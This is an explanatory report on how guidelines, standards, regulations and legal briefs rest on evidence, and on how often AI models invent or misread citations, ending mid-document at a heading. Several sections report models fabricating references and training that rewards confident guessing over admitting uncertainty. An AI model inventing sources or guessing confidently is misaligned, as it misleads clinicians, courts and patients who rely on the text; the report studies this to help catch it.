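# AI-drafted guidelines, standards, regulations and legal briefs, and who checks them

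## How official texts are tied to evidence

Clinical guidelines draw their authority from medical studies, technical standards from engineering experience, government regulations from statutes, and legal briefs from earlier court decisions. Few readers check that support. A doctor who follows a guideline trusts that somebody read the trials, and a builder who follows a fire code trusts that a committee debated the numbers. The people who write these texts now produce some drafts with large language models, which generate text from patterns in the text they were trained on. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false content as fact, such as references to studies and cases that do not exist.

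### Four kinds of text and the people who check them

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations about care that seldom has legal force. Doctors follow it because of the evidence behind it. The US Institute of Medicine's 2011 definition, reproduced by the guideline publisher Guideline Central, requires a systematic review (finding and appraising all studies on a question, using a method fixed in advance) and a weighing of benefits against harms. An expert panel turns the review into recommendations, usually with a rating method called GRADE, and outside experts read the result. For example, the panel for the *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on low back pain held seven online meetings, settled disagreements by a 60% vote when discussion failed, and then sent the text to independent reviewers.

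Technical standards and engineering codes get their force from adoption. Companies write them into contracts, and legislatures write them into law. A World Trade Organization agreement also gives International Standards a special status, according to the joint *Directives* of the two main international standards organisations (ISO/IEC, 2026). A committee called the consensus body checks the text. After several rounds of drafts, it votes and must deal with objections. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so it need not be unanimous. Committees must respond to every comment, and a country's vote against a draft counts only if it gives technical reasons.

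The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, has similar rules. Under ANSI (2025), which ANSI (2026) has kept in effect without change, no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats on a body that writes safety standards. Developers must give every objector a written answer with reasons. They must also offer appeals on procedure, such as whether the committee gave a technical point a fair hearing, but they need not offer appeals on whether the committee got the point right. All this depends on someone objecting, so a wrong number that no participant notices can pass every vote.

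A US regulation binds people because Congress gave an agency the power to issue it. Before using that power, an agency normally goes through notice and comment, which the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes. The agency publishes its proposal with the data and reasoning behind it, and anyone may comment. It must base its conclusions on the rulemaking record (the comments, scientific data, expert opinions and facts it has gathered), not simply on a count of comments for and against, and it must answer the major criticisms when it publishes the final rule. The time for comment is limited, and according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), the governing statute sets no minimum, though an executive order recommends at least 60 days. Agencies can skip the procedure for good cause, such as an emergency. They need not use it for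 guidance documents that only explain existing rules, though they sometimes invite comments on those.

The last check on a regulation is a court. Section 706 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. In practice, judges ask whether the agency explained its choice reasonably and whether the record supports it. Under the section, judges decide only the questions put before them, so someone harmed by the rule has to sue before a court will consider a bad citation. Judges must also consider whether an error was prejudicial, so a false reference that made no difference to the outcome may not undo a rule.

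A legal brief has no force until a judge accepts its argument. It rests on statutes and past decisions, and the lawyer who signs it is the first person responsible for them. Rule 3.3, as printed in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or knowingly leave a material one they made earlier uncorrected. A lawyer must also disclose a decision from the controlling jurisdiction that directly hurts the client's case if the lawyer knows of it and the other side has missed it. As worded, the rule covers only knowing violations, so a lawyer who files an invented case without realizing it breaks the rule only by failing to correct the filing after finding out. A comment to the D.C. Bar's version is stricter about statements a lawyer makes personally, as in an affidavit. The lawyer must know them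 to be true or believe them after "a reasonably diligent inquiry". The next people who can check the brief are the opponent, who has every reason to look up the cases, and the judge.

### One recommendation, from trial to wording

Medicine has the longest path from evidence to official wording. Suppose an invented drug, selvorin, might prevent blood clots in the leg after hip surgery. The guideline panel first defines its question in the form that *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) recommends: a population (adults after hip surgery), an intervention (selvorin), a comparison (placebo) and an outcome (clots within 30 days).

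In the first randomised trial, clots form in 24 of the 200 patients on placebo (12%) and 14 of the 200 on selvorin (7%). The difference could still be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from slight harm to a benefit of about 11 percentage points. The systematic reviewers then find two more trials of the same size, with the same result to keep the arithmetic simple. Together the three trials show 50 fewer clots per 1,000 patients on selvorin than on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 83 fewer.

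Now the panel rates its certainty. GRADE has four levels (high, moderate, low and very low), and BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains how a panel moves between them. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The panel can then take off one or two levels for each of five reasons:

- risk of bias, where flaws in the studies' design or conduct could have distorted the results;
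- imprecision, where the confidence interval is so wide that the right decision differs from one end to the other;
- inconsistency, where the studies disagree;
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question;
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared.

Less often the panel adds levels, for instance when the effect is very large or grows steadily with the dose.

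In two of the selvorin trials the doctors knew who was getting the drug, so the panel lowers the certainty of the evidence by one level for risk of bias. The panel also judged that, given the drug's side effects, patients would want it only if it prevented at least 20 clots per 1,000. The interval runs from 17 to 83. The panel would advise against the drug at the bottom of that range and in favour of it at the top, so it takes off another level for imprecision, which leaves the evidence at low certainty. A different panel might not have marked the evidence down for the first flaw and would then have rated it moderate. BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that two people can reasonably disagree about the same evidence. Under GRADE, the panel writes down each step so that readers can dispute it.

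The certainty rating then limits how strongly a finding can be worded. Under the GRADE conventions listed in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the writer can report only that the effects are very uncertain. Recommendations are either strong or conditional. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt (2025) generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, and makes recommendations based on less certain evidence conditional except in special circumstances. The selvorin panel therefore writes that the drug may reduce clots, and uses "we suggest" for its conditional recommendation.

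In the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline*, "we recommend" means that almost all informed patients would follow the advice and that policymakers can adopt it in most situations. "We suggest" means that a substantial number of informed patients would choose differently, so the doctor should take time to decide with the patient.

### Five ways the link can break

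Suppose someone now drafts the selvorin chapter, with or without a language model. The tie between text and evidence can fail in several ways.

- A fabricated citation refers to a case, study or document that does not exist. The draft cites a further selvorin trial that never took place.
- A misattributed citation joins real parts wrongly. The authors of the first trial are correct, but the title and journal belong to another paper.
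- An unsupporting citation points to a real source that does not back the claim. The draft cites the first trial as proof that selvorin prevents deaths, when the investigators counted only clots.
- Omitted evidence leaves no mark on the page. A fourth trial, with 600 patients, found 30 clots in each group of 300. Adding it cuts the benefit from 50 fewer clots per 1,000 to about 33, and the draft does not mention it.
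- Wording stronger than the evidence can sit on top of perfect references: "Selvorin reduces clots. We recommend it."

A quick lookup works well for the first two. Researchers at Columbia University used one to audit 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software took the identifier attached to each reference, fetched the record filed under it, and compared that record's details with those in the citing paper. It filtered the mismatches and searched four databases for those that remained. A reference found in none of them counted as fabricated, and one found under a different identifier counted as a reference error. When the software flagged a fabrication, it was right about 91% of the time.

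The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rise fits the spread of language models, though the researchers say that paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the database covers may also have contributed. The fabricated references look real because they fit the paper's narrow topic, follow the correct format and often carry the names of real researchers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) adds that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, and that systematic reviews had already cited some of the fakes. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, concludes that a guideline developer "has no way of knowing" that such evidence does not exist. That seems too strong,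 because a reviewer who tries to open the study will fail, and the audit's method shows that a machine can easily do the same check. The danger is that people copy references from one paper to the next without opening them.

A lookup doesn't catch a citation that fails to support its claim, because the source is real. Somebody has to read the source, and they often need to know the field. People made this kind of error long before language models existed. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which readers had compared about 32,000 statements in medical papers with their cited sources. They estimated that 16.9% of statements were incorrect and that 8.0% had a major error, usually one where the source does not support the claim at all. One early study found an author writing of "42 patients" where the source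 described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, a minor error. Another author made a firm claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Results vary widely between studies, so the averages are rough, but the error rate has not improved in 40 years.

The Columbia software checked 97.1 million references and found that about one in 24,000 was fabricated, a fault that a lookup can detect. Baethge and Jergas found a major error in about one statement in twelve. The methods and periods differ too much for an exact ratio, but in published medicine these major errors, which a lookup misses, have been far more common than fabricated references.

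Checking the reference list cannot reveal omitted evidence. Someone has to search again or already know the literature. Each of the four systems has some way to catch omissions. Guideline developers do systematic reviews, agencies and standards committees let outsiders send in what the drafters left out, and lawyers must disclose adverse decisions, which their opponents are also looking for.

If the panel has recorded "low certainty" beside a sentence, an editor or a simple program can query the word "reduces" as an overstatement, but neither can tell whether "low" was the right rating. Some mismatches between wording and evidence are deliberate, because GRADE allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence in special circumstances. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examines such cases across a suite of national guidelines.

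A journal can also retract a trial after everyone has checked the citation to it. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked reviews that included trials that were later retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that they found 1,330 retracted trials in 847 systematic reviews, and that evidence from 68 distorted reviews had reached 157 guideline documents. Only 5% of the reviews were corrected. A lookup would find most retractions, but only if someone ran it again after publication.

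### Validation and provenance

Validation means the checks a text must pass before it takes effect, and the people who carry them out: the panel's vote, the committee's answers to objections, the comment period, the judge's reading. Provenance is a record of where a statement came from, including its source, the tool that drafted it and the person who checked it. The selvorin panel's rating sheet is a partial provenance record because it links the word "may" to two named flaws in three named trials. A bare footnote is a much poorer record because it identifies a document without showing that anyone opened it.

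When a person drafted a text, readers could usually take a footnote as a sign that the writer had at least come across the source. That inference was never safe, as the error rates in medicine show, but it let reviewers focus on the argument and spot-check the references. A language model can write a sentence that reads like an expert's and attach a well-formed reference that no one involved has seen. Panels, committees, commenters and judges still check these texts, but most of their procedures developed when people wrote every draft. Which of their checks still work when a model writes it?

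## Tests of how often models invent or misread sources

Researchers measure how often models invent or misread sources by giving them questions or research tasks and checking the raw answers. Early tests found that chatbots invented many references. In tests from 2026, research agents (models that search and read over many steps) usually invented far fewer, but they still quite often cited real sources that didn't support the claim.

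### How a model produces a reference that does not exist

A language model writes by computing, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model on a very large body of text until its predictions come close to what people wrote.

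Suppose a drafter asks a model without a search tool for a reference to support a sentence about selvorin, the invented clot drug. The model reproduces the form of a reference very reliably because its training text contained millions of them. It starts with a surname that is common among people who publish on blood clots. It then adds a likely title, such as "Selvorin for the prevention of thrombosis after hip surgery: a randomised trial", followed by a likely blood-disease journal, a year and a volume number in the right range. Each piece fits the ones before it, but the model never looks up the whole reference in a catalogue.

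A model often gets the reference for a famous paper right, because that reference occurs many times in the training text and one continuation is far more likely than the rest. An obscure trial may occur there once or twice, or never. Many surnames and titles are then about equally likely, and the model still produces one.

Partly correct references arise the same way. If a reference has six parts and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, all six will be right about 53% of the time. Most of the rest will be misattributed citations. The fakes in the Columbia University audit often carried real researchers' names, which fits this account.

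In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the errors statistically. They relate writing to the simpler task of sorting statements into correct and incorrect ones, and argue that where a model cannot tell the two apart, ordinary statistical pressure in training will lead it to write some of the incorrect ones. A model can learn to avoid misspellings because they break patterns that occur everywhere in the training text, but a false reference to an obscure trial breaks no such pattern.

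*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews explanations of hallucination, cites a mathematical proof that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. This matters less for references than it may seem, because the proof doesn't establish how often models get citations wrong, and people can check a catalogue to see whether a paper exists.

### Why training can reward a guess

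After pretraining, developers train the model further and judge progress partly by test scores. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises a model's average score even when the guess is unlikely to be right. With a 20% chance of being right, a model averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare this to students facing a hard exam. They would rather change the scoring of the main benchmarks than add more tests of hallucination, because developers mostly compete on the main ones.

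If wrong answers lose points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is likely enough to be correct. Let *p* be the chance that it is. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses three points, the average is 4*p* − 3, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. The appropriate penalty for an invented trial in a clinical guideline is presumably much higher still.

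Human ratings can also push models towards guessing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. The problem gets worse when another language model does the grading. With references, a human rater comparing a tidy list of five papers with "I could not confirm that any trial exists" may well choose the list, unless they look the papers up.

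Models can do better than this, though. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably good at estimating whether their own answers are right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) compared that Google model with its predecessor on factual questions. Both got about 53% right, but the newer model guessed less. Of the questions it did not get right, the older model gave a wrong answer to 88%, compared with 50% for the newer one.

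### How often current models guess

Those figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test that the firm Artificial Analysis designed to penalise guessing. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. A language model wrote the first version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, repaired faulty ones and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current version has 3,000 questions, so its results are not directly comparable with earlier results.

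The questions test what a model can recall about law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. They do not ask for references, so the test measures a tendency that leads to invented citations but does not count the citations.

The "hallucination rates" of leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

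According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the first figure is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions GPT-6.2 Astra did not get right, including partial answers and questions it declined. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the figure does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong.

Out of 100 typical questions from the test, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right, answers about 5 incorrectly, and declines or only partly answers the other 37. Its hallucination rate is roughly 11% because it counts only the 42 questions the model didn't get right, but only 5% of all its responses are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which allows the same calculation for other models. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, so it must get about 65 of 100 questions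 right and 17 wrong.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of full answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | about 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | between 65% and 79% | 12% to 20% | 59% | 14% to 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | about 13% |

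The figures marked "about" and the ranges are calculated from figures that Artificial Analysis publishes. The firm ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy is somewhere between those of the two Claude models. The last column excludes partial answers.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score of any model, but its hallucination rate is well over half. It answers most questions correctly, but usually guesses when it lacks the answer. A less capable model can have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate on the firm's list, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless.

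The last column is probably the most relevant to someone drafting a guideline or a brief, because they have an answer in front of them and want to know how far to trust it. On that measure Claude Opus 5.5 is wrong about three times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon, although it also gets more questions right. A drafter who intends to check everything might therefore reasonably prefer Claude. Gemini is safer for a drafter who will check only a sample, because it declines to answer more often, and someone can notice a gap in the draft and look into it.

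Newer releases don't always guess less. OpenAI's previous top model, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%, against 59% for its successor, and Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher rate than Argon. Developers' own figures can also differ widely from independent ones. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Both are so far below Artificial Analysis's 50% for the same model that they must measure something else. A hallucination rate is hard to use unless its publisher states the questions and the denominator.

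### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Few professionals need to rely on a model's recall, because in retrieval-augmented generation the software first fetches documents and the model then writes from them. A typical system turns the user's question into a search, runs it over a collection such as a database of court decisions, and ranks the passages it finds. It adds the top few to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer with links to those passages. This removes the main cause of fabricated references, because the model can copy a citation from a document in its input, but several other kinds of error are still possible.

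Search software may fetch the wrong document because it ranks passages largely by how closely they resemble the question, and the closest match can come from the wrong country, court or group of patients. For example, a query about selvorin after hip surgery might bring up a trial in knee surgery. The reference would be real and the link would work, but the trial would be at best indirect evidence about hip surgery.

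The model may also misread the right document. Court decisions set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and a model can report that argument as the ruling. A medical paper may discuss deaths in its introduction but count only clots in its results, and a model can cite it as evidence about deaths. In both cases, the cited document doesn't support the claim.

Sources can also lose their authority. The US Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* allowed states to regulate abortion as long as they did not impose an "undue burden", but the Court overruled it in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Databases still contain thirty years of opinions that apply the old test, and these closely match questions about abortion law. Medicine has the same problem with retracted trials and superseded guidelines. To avoid it, a system has to rank results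 using a record of what happened to each document after publication.

Sometimes the collection a retrieval tool searches contains a fake source. In 2023 a federal judge sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases and attached one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the opinion as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both loaded the full text of the invented decision and linked its citations to other invented cases. They removed the text within days and now put warnings on such opinions. A tool searching either database during those days could have fetched the fake and quoted it accurately.

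Finally, the model may ignore the search results, or find nothing useful in them, and write from memory. The answer then has all the problems of recall, but looks as if it is based on documents.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

The best-known measurement of these remaining errors is *Hallucination-Free?* by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University (2025), which tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. Both companies had advertised retrieval as a remedy for invented cases. The researchers wrote just over 200 questions and registered them before running the test, so that they could not drop any after seeing the results. Many were ordinary research questions about what the law requires. Others depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law, or asked for a simple fact about a case. A smaller group contained a false premise,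 such as a question asking why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage, when she had joined it.

The researchers scored each answer by hand, judging whether it was correct, incorrect or a refusal, and whether the sources it cited supported what it said. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect, or if it cited a source for something the source did not establish. Refusals, and correct answers without proper citations, counted as incomplete.

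On this scoring, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, a general model that answered without retrieval, hallucinated on 43%. These rates are shares of all questions, so they are comparable to the second column of figures in the table above, not the 59% and the 50%. Ask Practical Law AI was much less useful than Lexis+ AI despite the similar hallucination rate, because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

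Some of the errors were of the kind one would expect from retrieval. When asked which standard applies to abortion regulations, Lexis+ AI gave the undue-burden test from *Casey* as current law. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Ginsburg had dissented and added more false details. Lawyers who checked only that the cited cases existed would have missed the Lexis+ AI error, because *Casey* is a real case that used to be good law.

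UNC Law Library still cites the range of 17% to 33% as evidence that legal tools with retrieval hallucinate. The range is good evidence of that, but it comes from a 2024 test and vendors have since changed their products, so it should not serve as an estimate for tools on sale now. The questions were also deliberately demanding, and routine work might have produced fewer errors even then. Old results for general chatbots vary even more. *BizSage* (2026) cites studies in which models working alone invented between 14% and 95% of their references. That variation mostly reflects differences in models, subjects and prompts.

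### Whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim

Newer tests measure separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim, because a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) covers commercial models and "deep research" agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. It reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited were fabricated. It also cites an earlier test in which the linked page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search. A test of support that skips nonexistent addresses will give too high a score. For example, if an agent gives 100 citations, of which 10 are invented, and 90% of the real ones support their claims, the test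 would give a score of 90%, but a reader could rely on only 81 of the 100.

In medicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) most clearly separates invented sources from misread ones. It gave unsolved biomedical questions to research agents built on several models and collected 4,863 citations. It first checked whether each identifier, such as a PubMed number or a trial registration number, led to a real record. About 35 (0.7%) did not. The identifiers were real 99.6% of the time for the agent using Qwen3.6, 99.8% for the one using DeepSeek-V4, and 84.7% for the one using GLM-5.1. Most of the identifiers invented by the GLM-5.1 agent were trial registration numbers, which its output described as "based on training knowledge", even though the agent had search tools.

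For the second check, a language model read the title and abstract of each real record and judged whether it supported the claim. With GLM-5.1 as the judge, 15.9% of the citations failed, compared with 10.6% with Claude Opus. So roughly 500 to 740 citations pointed to real papers that did not support the claim, while 35 matched no real record. A hospital or journal that checked only whether the cited papers existed would have passed more than nine in ten of the bad citations.

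The support figures are less certain than the existence figures. The two judges disagree by about five percentage points, and neither read the full papers, so they may have rejected some citations whose support was in the body of the text and accepted others that the full text would contradict. The author also found a software fault that had turned about 11% of the extracted claims into bare reference fragments containing no claim, which the judge had marked as unsupported. The final figures come from a second round of judging after the fault was repaired. These problems are still much too small to explain the gap between the two kinds of error.

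These figures are similar to the error rates that Baethge and Jergas found for human authors, which suggests that research agents have not solved the problem of citations that don't support the claims they are attached to. The comparison can't reliably show which group cites more accurately, because the human figures come from people who compared papers with their sources, while the agents' figures come from models that read abstracts.

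Fabrication rates measured in one subject don't carry over well to others. *OpenBioRQ* contrasts its 0.7% with a fake-reference rate of about 54% in a test of research mathematics. Biomedicine has large public databases that give every paper and trial a stable number, which probably makes real references much easier to retrieve and copy. An agency lawyer looking for an unpublished engineering report has no comparable database to search.

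A real source can also come from the wrong field. *BizSage* describes a research agent for business studies and compares it with other agents. Its developers checked whether each cited work existed, had accurate details and was relevant to the topic. Their agent had no invented entries among 894, while two rivals, InternAgent-1.5 and EvoScientist, had five and two. About 40% of InternAgent-1.5's real citations came from unrelated fields. The ranking should be treated with caution because the developers were grading their own product.

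Legal tests don't separate invented sources from misread ones as cleanly. The Stanford researchers scored whether sources supported the claims, but their headline rate combines wrong statements of law with unsupported citations. A current test, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, gives agents 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Artificial Analysis runs it with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. A panel of three judges grades each piece of work, and the test also compares the work with the documents supplied for the task. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. That is a sensible standard for a brief, since one invented case can ruin it, but a single pass or fail doesn't show whether the agent invented a document or misread one.

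A finer test could use legal publishers' categories of suspect citations. UNC Law Library reports that in June 2026 Lexis was planning to label suspect citations in court opinions by type: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, or a fictional holding attributed to a real case. A database lookup finds the first two and a text search of the cited opinion finds the third, but someone has to read and understand the case to find the fourth.

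*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds no current benchmark that traces a claim to its citation, then to the passage in the source, and then checks the reliability of the source. One benchmark it describes, DeepResearch Bench, scores a report's quality separately from the accuracy of its citations, so a report can score well on quality even if some of its citations can't be verified. Source reliability matters a great deal in medicine. An agent could cite a small, badly biased selvorin trial, describe it accurately and pass both of the *OpenBioRQ* checks, although a GRADE panel would downgrade the evidence.

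### Drafts that a professional has edited

All of these tests score what the model or agent produced. At least one professional normally handles an official text before it is issued, so the benchmark rates cannot predict how many bad citations remain in the final version. At the *OpenBioRQ* rates, a draft with 100 citations would contain about one invented reference and 11 to 16 that don't support their claims. An editor who only confirms that each reference exists would remove the invented one but leave nearly all the other bad citations, while an editor who reads every source might remove most of them. The finished text could therefore contain anywhere from almost no bad citations to about 16, depending on editing that the benchmark doesn't cover.

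Editors probably catch some kinds of error more often than others. They notice a paper on the wrong disease more easily than one on the right disease that measured the wrong outcome. After a quick edit, the remaining errors may be fewer but harder for the next reviewer to spot.

Professionals also use the tools differently from testers. A lawyer who knows the field may ask a narrower question, discard a doubtful answer and try again, which should lower the error rate. Someone who uses the tool because they don't know the field is less likely to notice a wrong answer. Test questions with false premises are closer to this person's situation than to the experienced lawyer's.

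Editing can also introduce errors. If a model writes that selvorin "may reduce" clots and cites a trial that supports this, an editor who shortens the phrase to "reduces" makes a claim the citation doesn't support. An editor might also move a reference to the end of a paragraph, where it appears to cover three claims instead of one, or delete a clumsy phrase such as "based on training knowledge" that was the only sign nobody had looked a number up.

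## Trials of AI in clinical guideline work

Researchers have now tried language models on every task in writing a clinical guideline. The panel chooses its questions, reviewers search for studies, screen them and extract the data, and the panel then rates the certainty of the evidence, agrees on a recommendation and words it. Models do well when the answer is in a single document, and worse when they have to weigh many studies together. Most researchers judged the models by comparing them with experts, which works for a number copied from a trial but less well for judgements on which experts often disagree.

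### Choosing the questions

Panel members normally propose the questions that a guideline answers, so the guideline can omit something that matters to patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Development of Health Guideline Questions* (2024) describes an attempt to widen the range of questions for the 2024 guidelines of Allergic Rhinitis and its Impact on Asthma (ARIA), a group that publishes advice on hay fever and similar allergies.

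The researchers tried two ways of generating guideline questions. First, they collected 3,975 different popular searches about allergic rhinitis from Google Trends and picked out those that conveyed a question, partly by hand and partly with a language model. They rewrote the relevant ones by hand as 37 guideline questions, 22 of which no panel member had raised. Second, they asked a language model to propose questions in the role of either a patient or a clinician. It produced 22 relevant questions, 11 of which the panel had not raised.

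The panel made the final choice. It prioritised 39 questions, including six that its members had not thought of first. The model proposed four of these, and the other two came from people's Google searches. The two methods had produced up to 33 new questions, so the panel left out most of them.

Suggesting questions is probably the safest use of a model in guideline work, because a bad question takes up only a few minutes of the panel's time and can't put a false claim into the text. But ARIA is a single case, and the researchers counted relevant questions without testing whether the six additions made the guideline more useful or whether a survey of patients would have found them too. The introduction to the resulting guideline, *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)‐EAACI Guidelines—2024–2025 Revision*, describes it as assisted by AI and developed with GRADE.

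### Searching and screening

A database search can return thousands of records, and reviewers read the titles and abstracts to discard the irrelevant ones. Trials discarded by mistake are hard to spot later because they do not appear in the finished reference list.

For *Large language model-generated clinical practice guideline for appendicitis*, Boyle, Huo and Sylla (2025) tried ChatGPT-4, Google Gemini and the AI search services Consensus and Perplexity in February 2024. The tools could write a database query, but they could not do a systematic search on their own and did not screen studies reliably.

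Eighteen months later, models that searched the web on their own still found different literature from the experts. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, used two such models to search for new evidence on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. The specialists who updated the guideline added 26 new publications, of which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited one and OpenAI's o4-mini-high cited three. About a fifth of each model's sources were news reports. Some of the gap may be harmless, since a model can get a trial's result from a regulator's web page without citing the paper, but a guideline has to cite the paper itself.

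Screening is easier to hand over to a model because people have already run the search and supply the records. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models with human reviewers on five reviews of 485 to 3,966 records each. The main measure was recall, the share of eligible studies that the model kept. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 90% to 100% of eligible studies and would have saved reviewers 62% to 97% of the reading. Qwen 2.5 would have saved the most reading but kept only 77% to 89% of eligible studies.

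In a review with 20 eligible studies, 90% recall means missing two. The harm depends on which two, since missing one large study, such as the fourth selvorin trial, can make the benefit look larger than it is.

Human reviewers also wrongly exclude relevant studies, and *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* puts the risk at about 13% for a reviewer working alone. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) wrote the statement for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, and three similar organisations. The statement suggests using a model as a second reader. If the model missed 10% of relevant studies, and its mistakes were independent of the reviewer's, the two together would miss only about 1.3%. The real figure would probably be higher, because a vague abstract is likely to mislead both.

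An AI system built for systematic reviews has done better than the people whose reviews it repeated. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) describes otto-SR, which uses language models to screen studies, extract data and assess risk of bias. Its developers used it to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work they equate to about 12 years of one person's time. In the median review, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies and found two eligible ones that the original reviewers had probably missed. The new analyses made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. A guideline panel relying on any of those three reviews might have had to reconsider its advice.

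### Extracting the data

Reviewers next copy the details of each study into a table: how many patients took part, what the investigators measured and what they found. Knauer and colleagues tested this step alone on 80 landmark cancer studies, giving each model only the name of the study and asking for ten details. With web access, o4-mini-high scored 99.2%. Gemini scored 94.8% with web search and 82.3% without it, and two small open models scored below 20%. These scores are probably higher than models would get in a typical review, because near misses earned half marks and landmark studies are easier to find than obscure ones.

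Other tests found higher error rates. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers, with errors in 5.2% of the data the model extracted. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, cite earlier studies with error rates of 4% to 31% and a median of 14%. They also cite research in which up to half of the data items that people extracted contained errors, depending on the reviewer's experience and the topic. These figures are a good reason to have a person and a model extract the same data separately and then to check every disagreement, although this won't catch an error that both make.

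### Rating the certainty of the evidence

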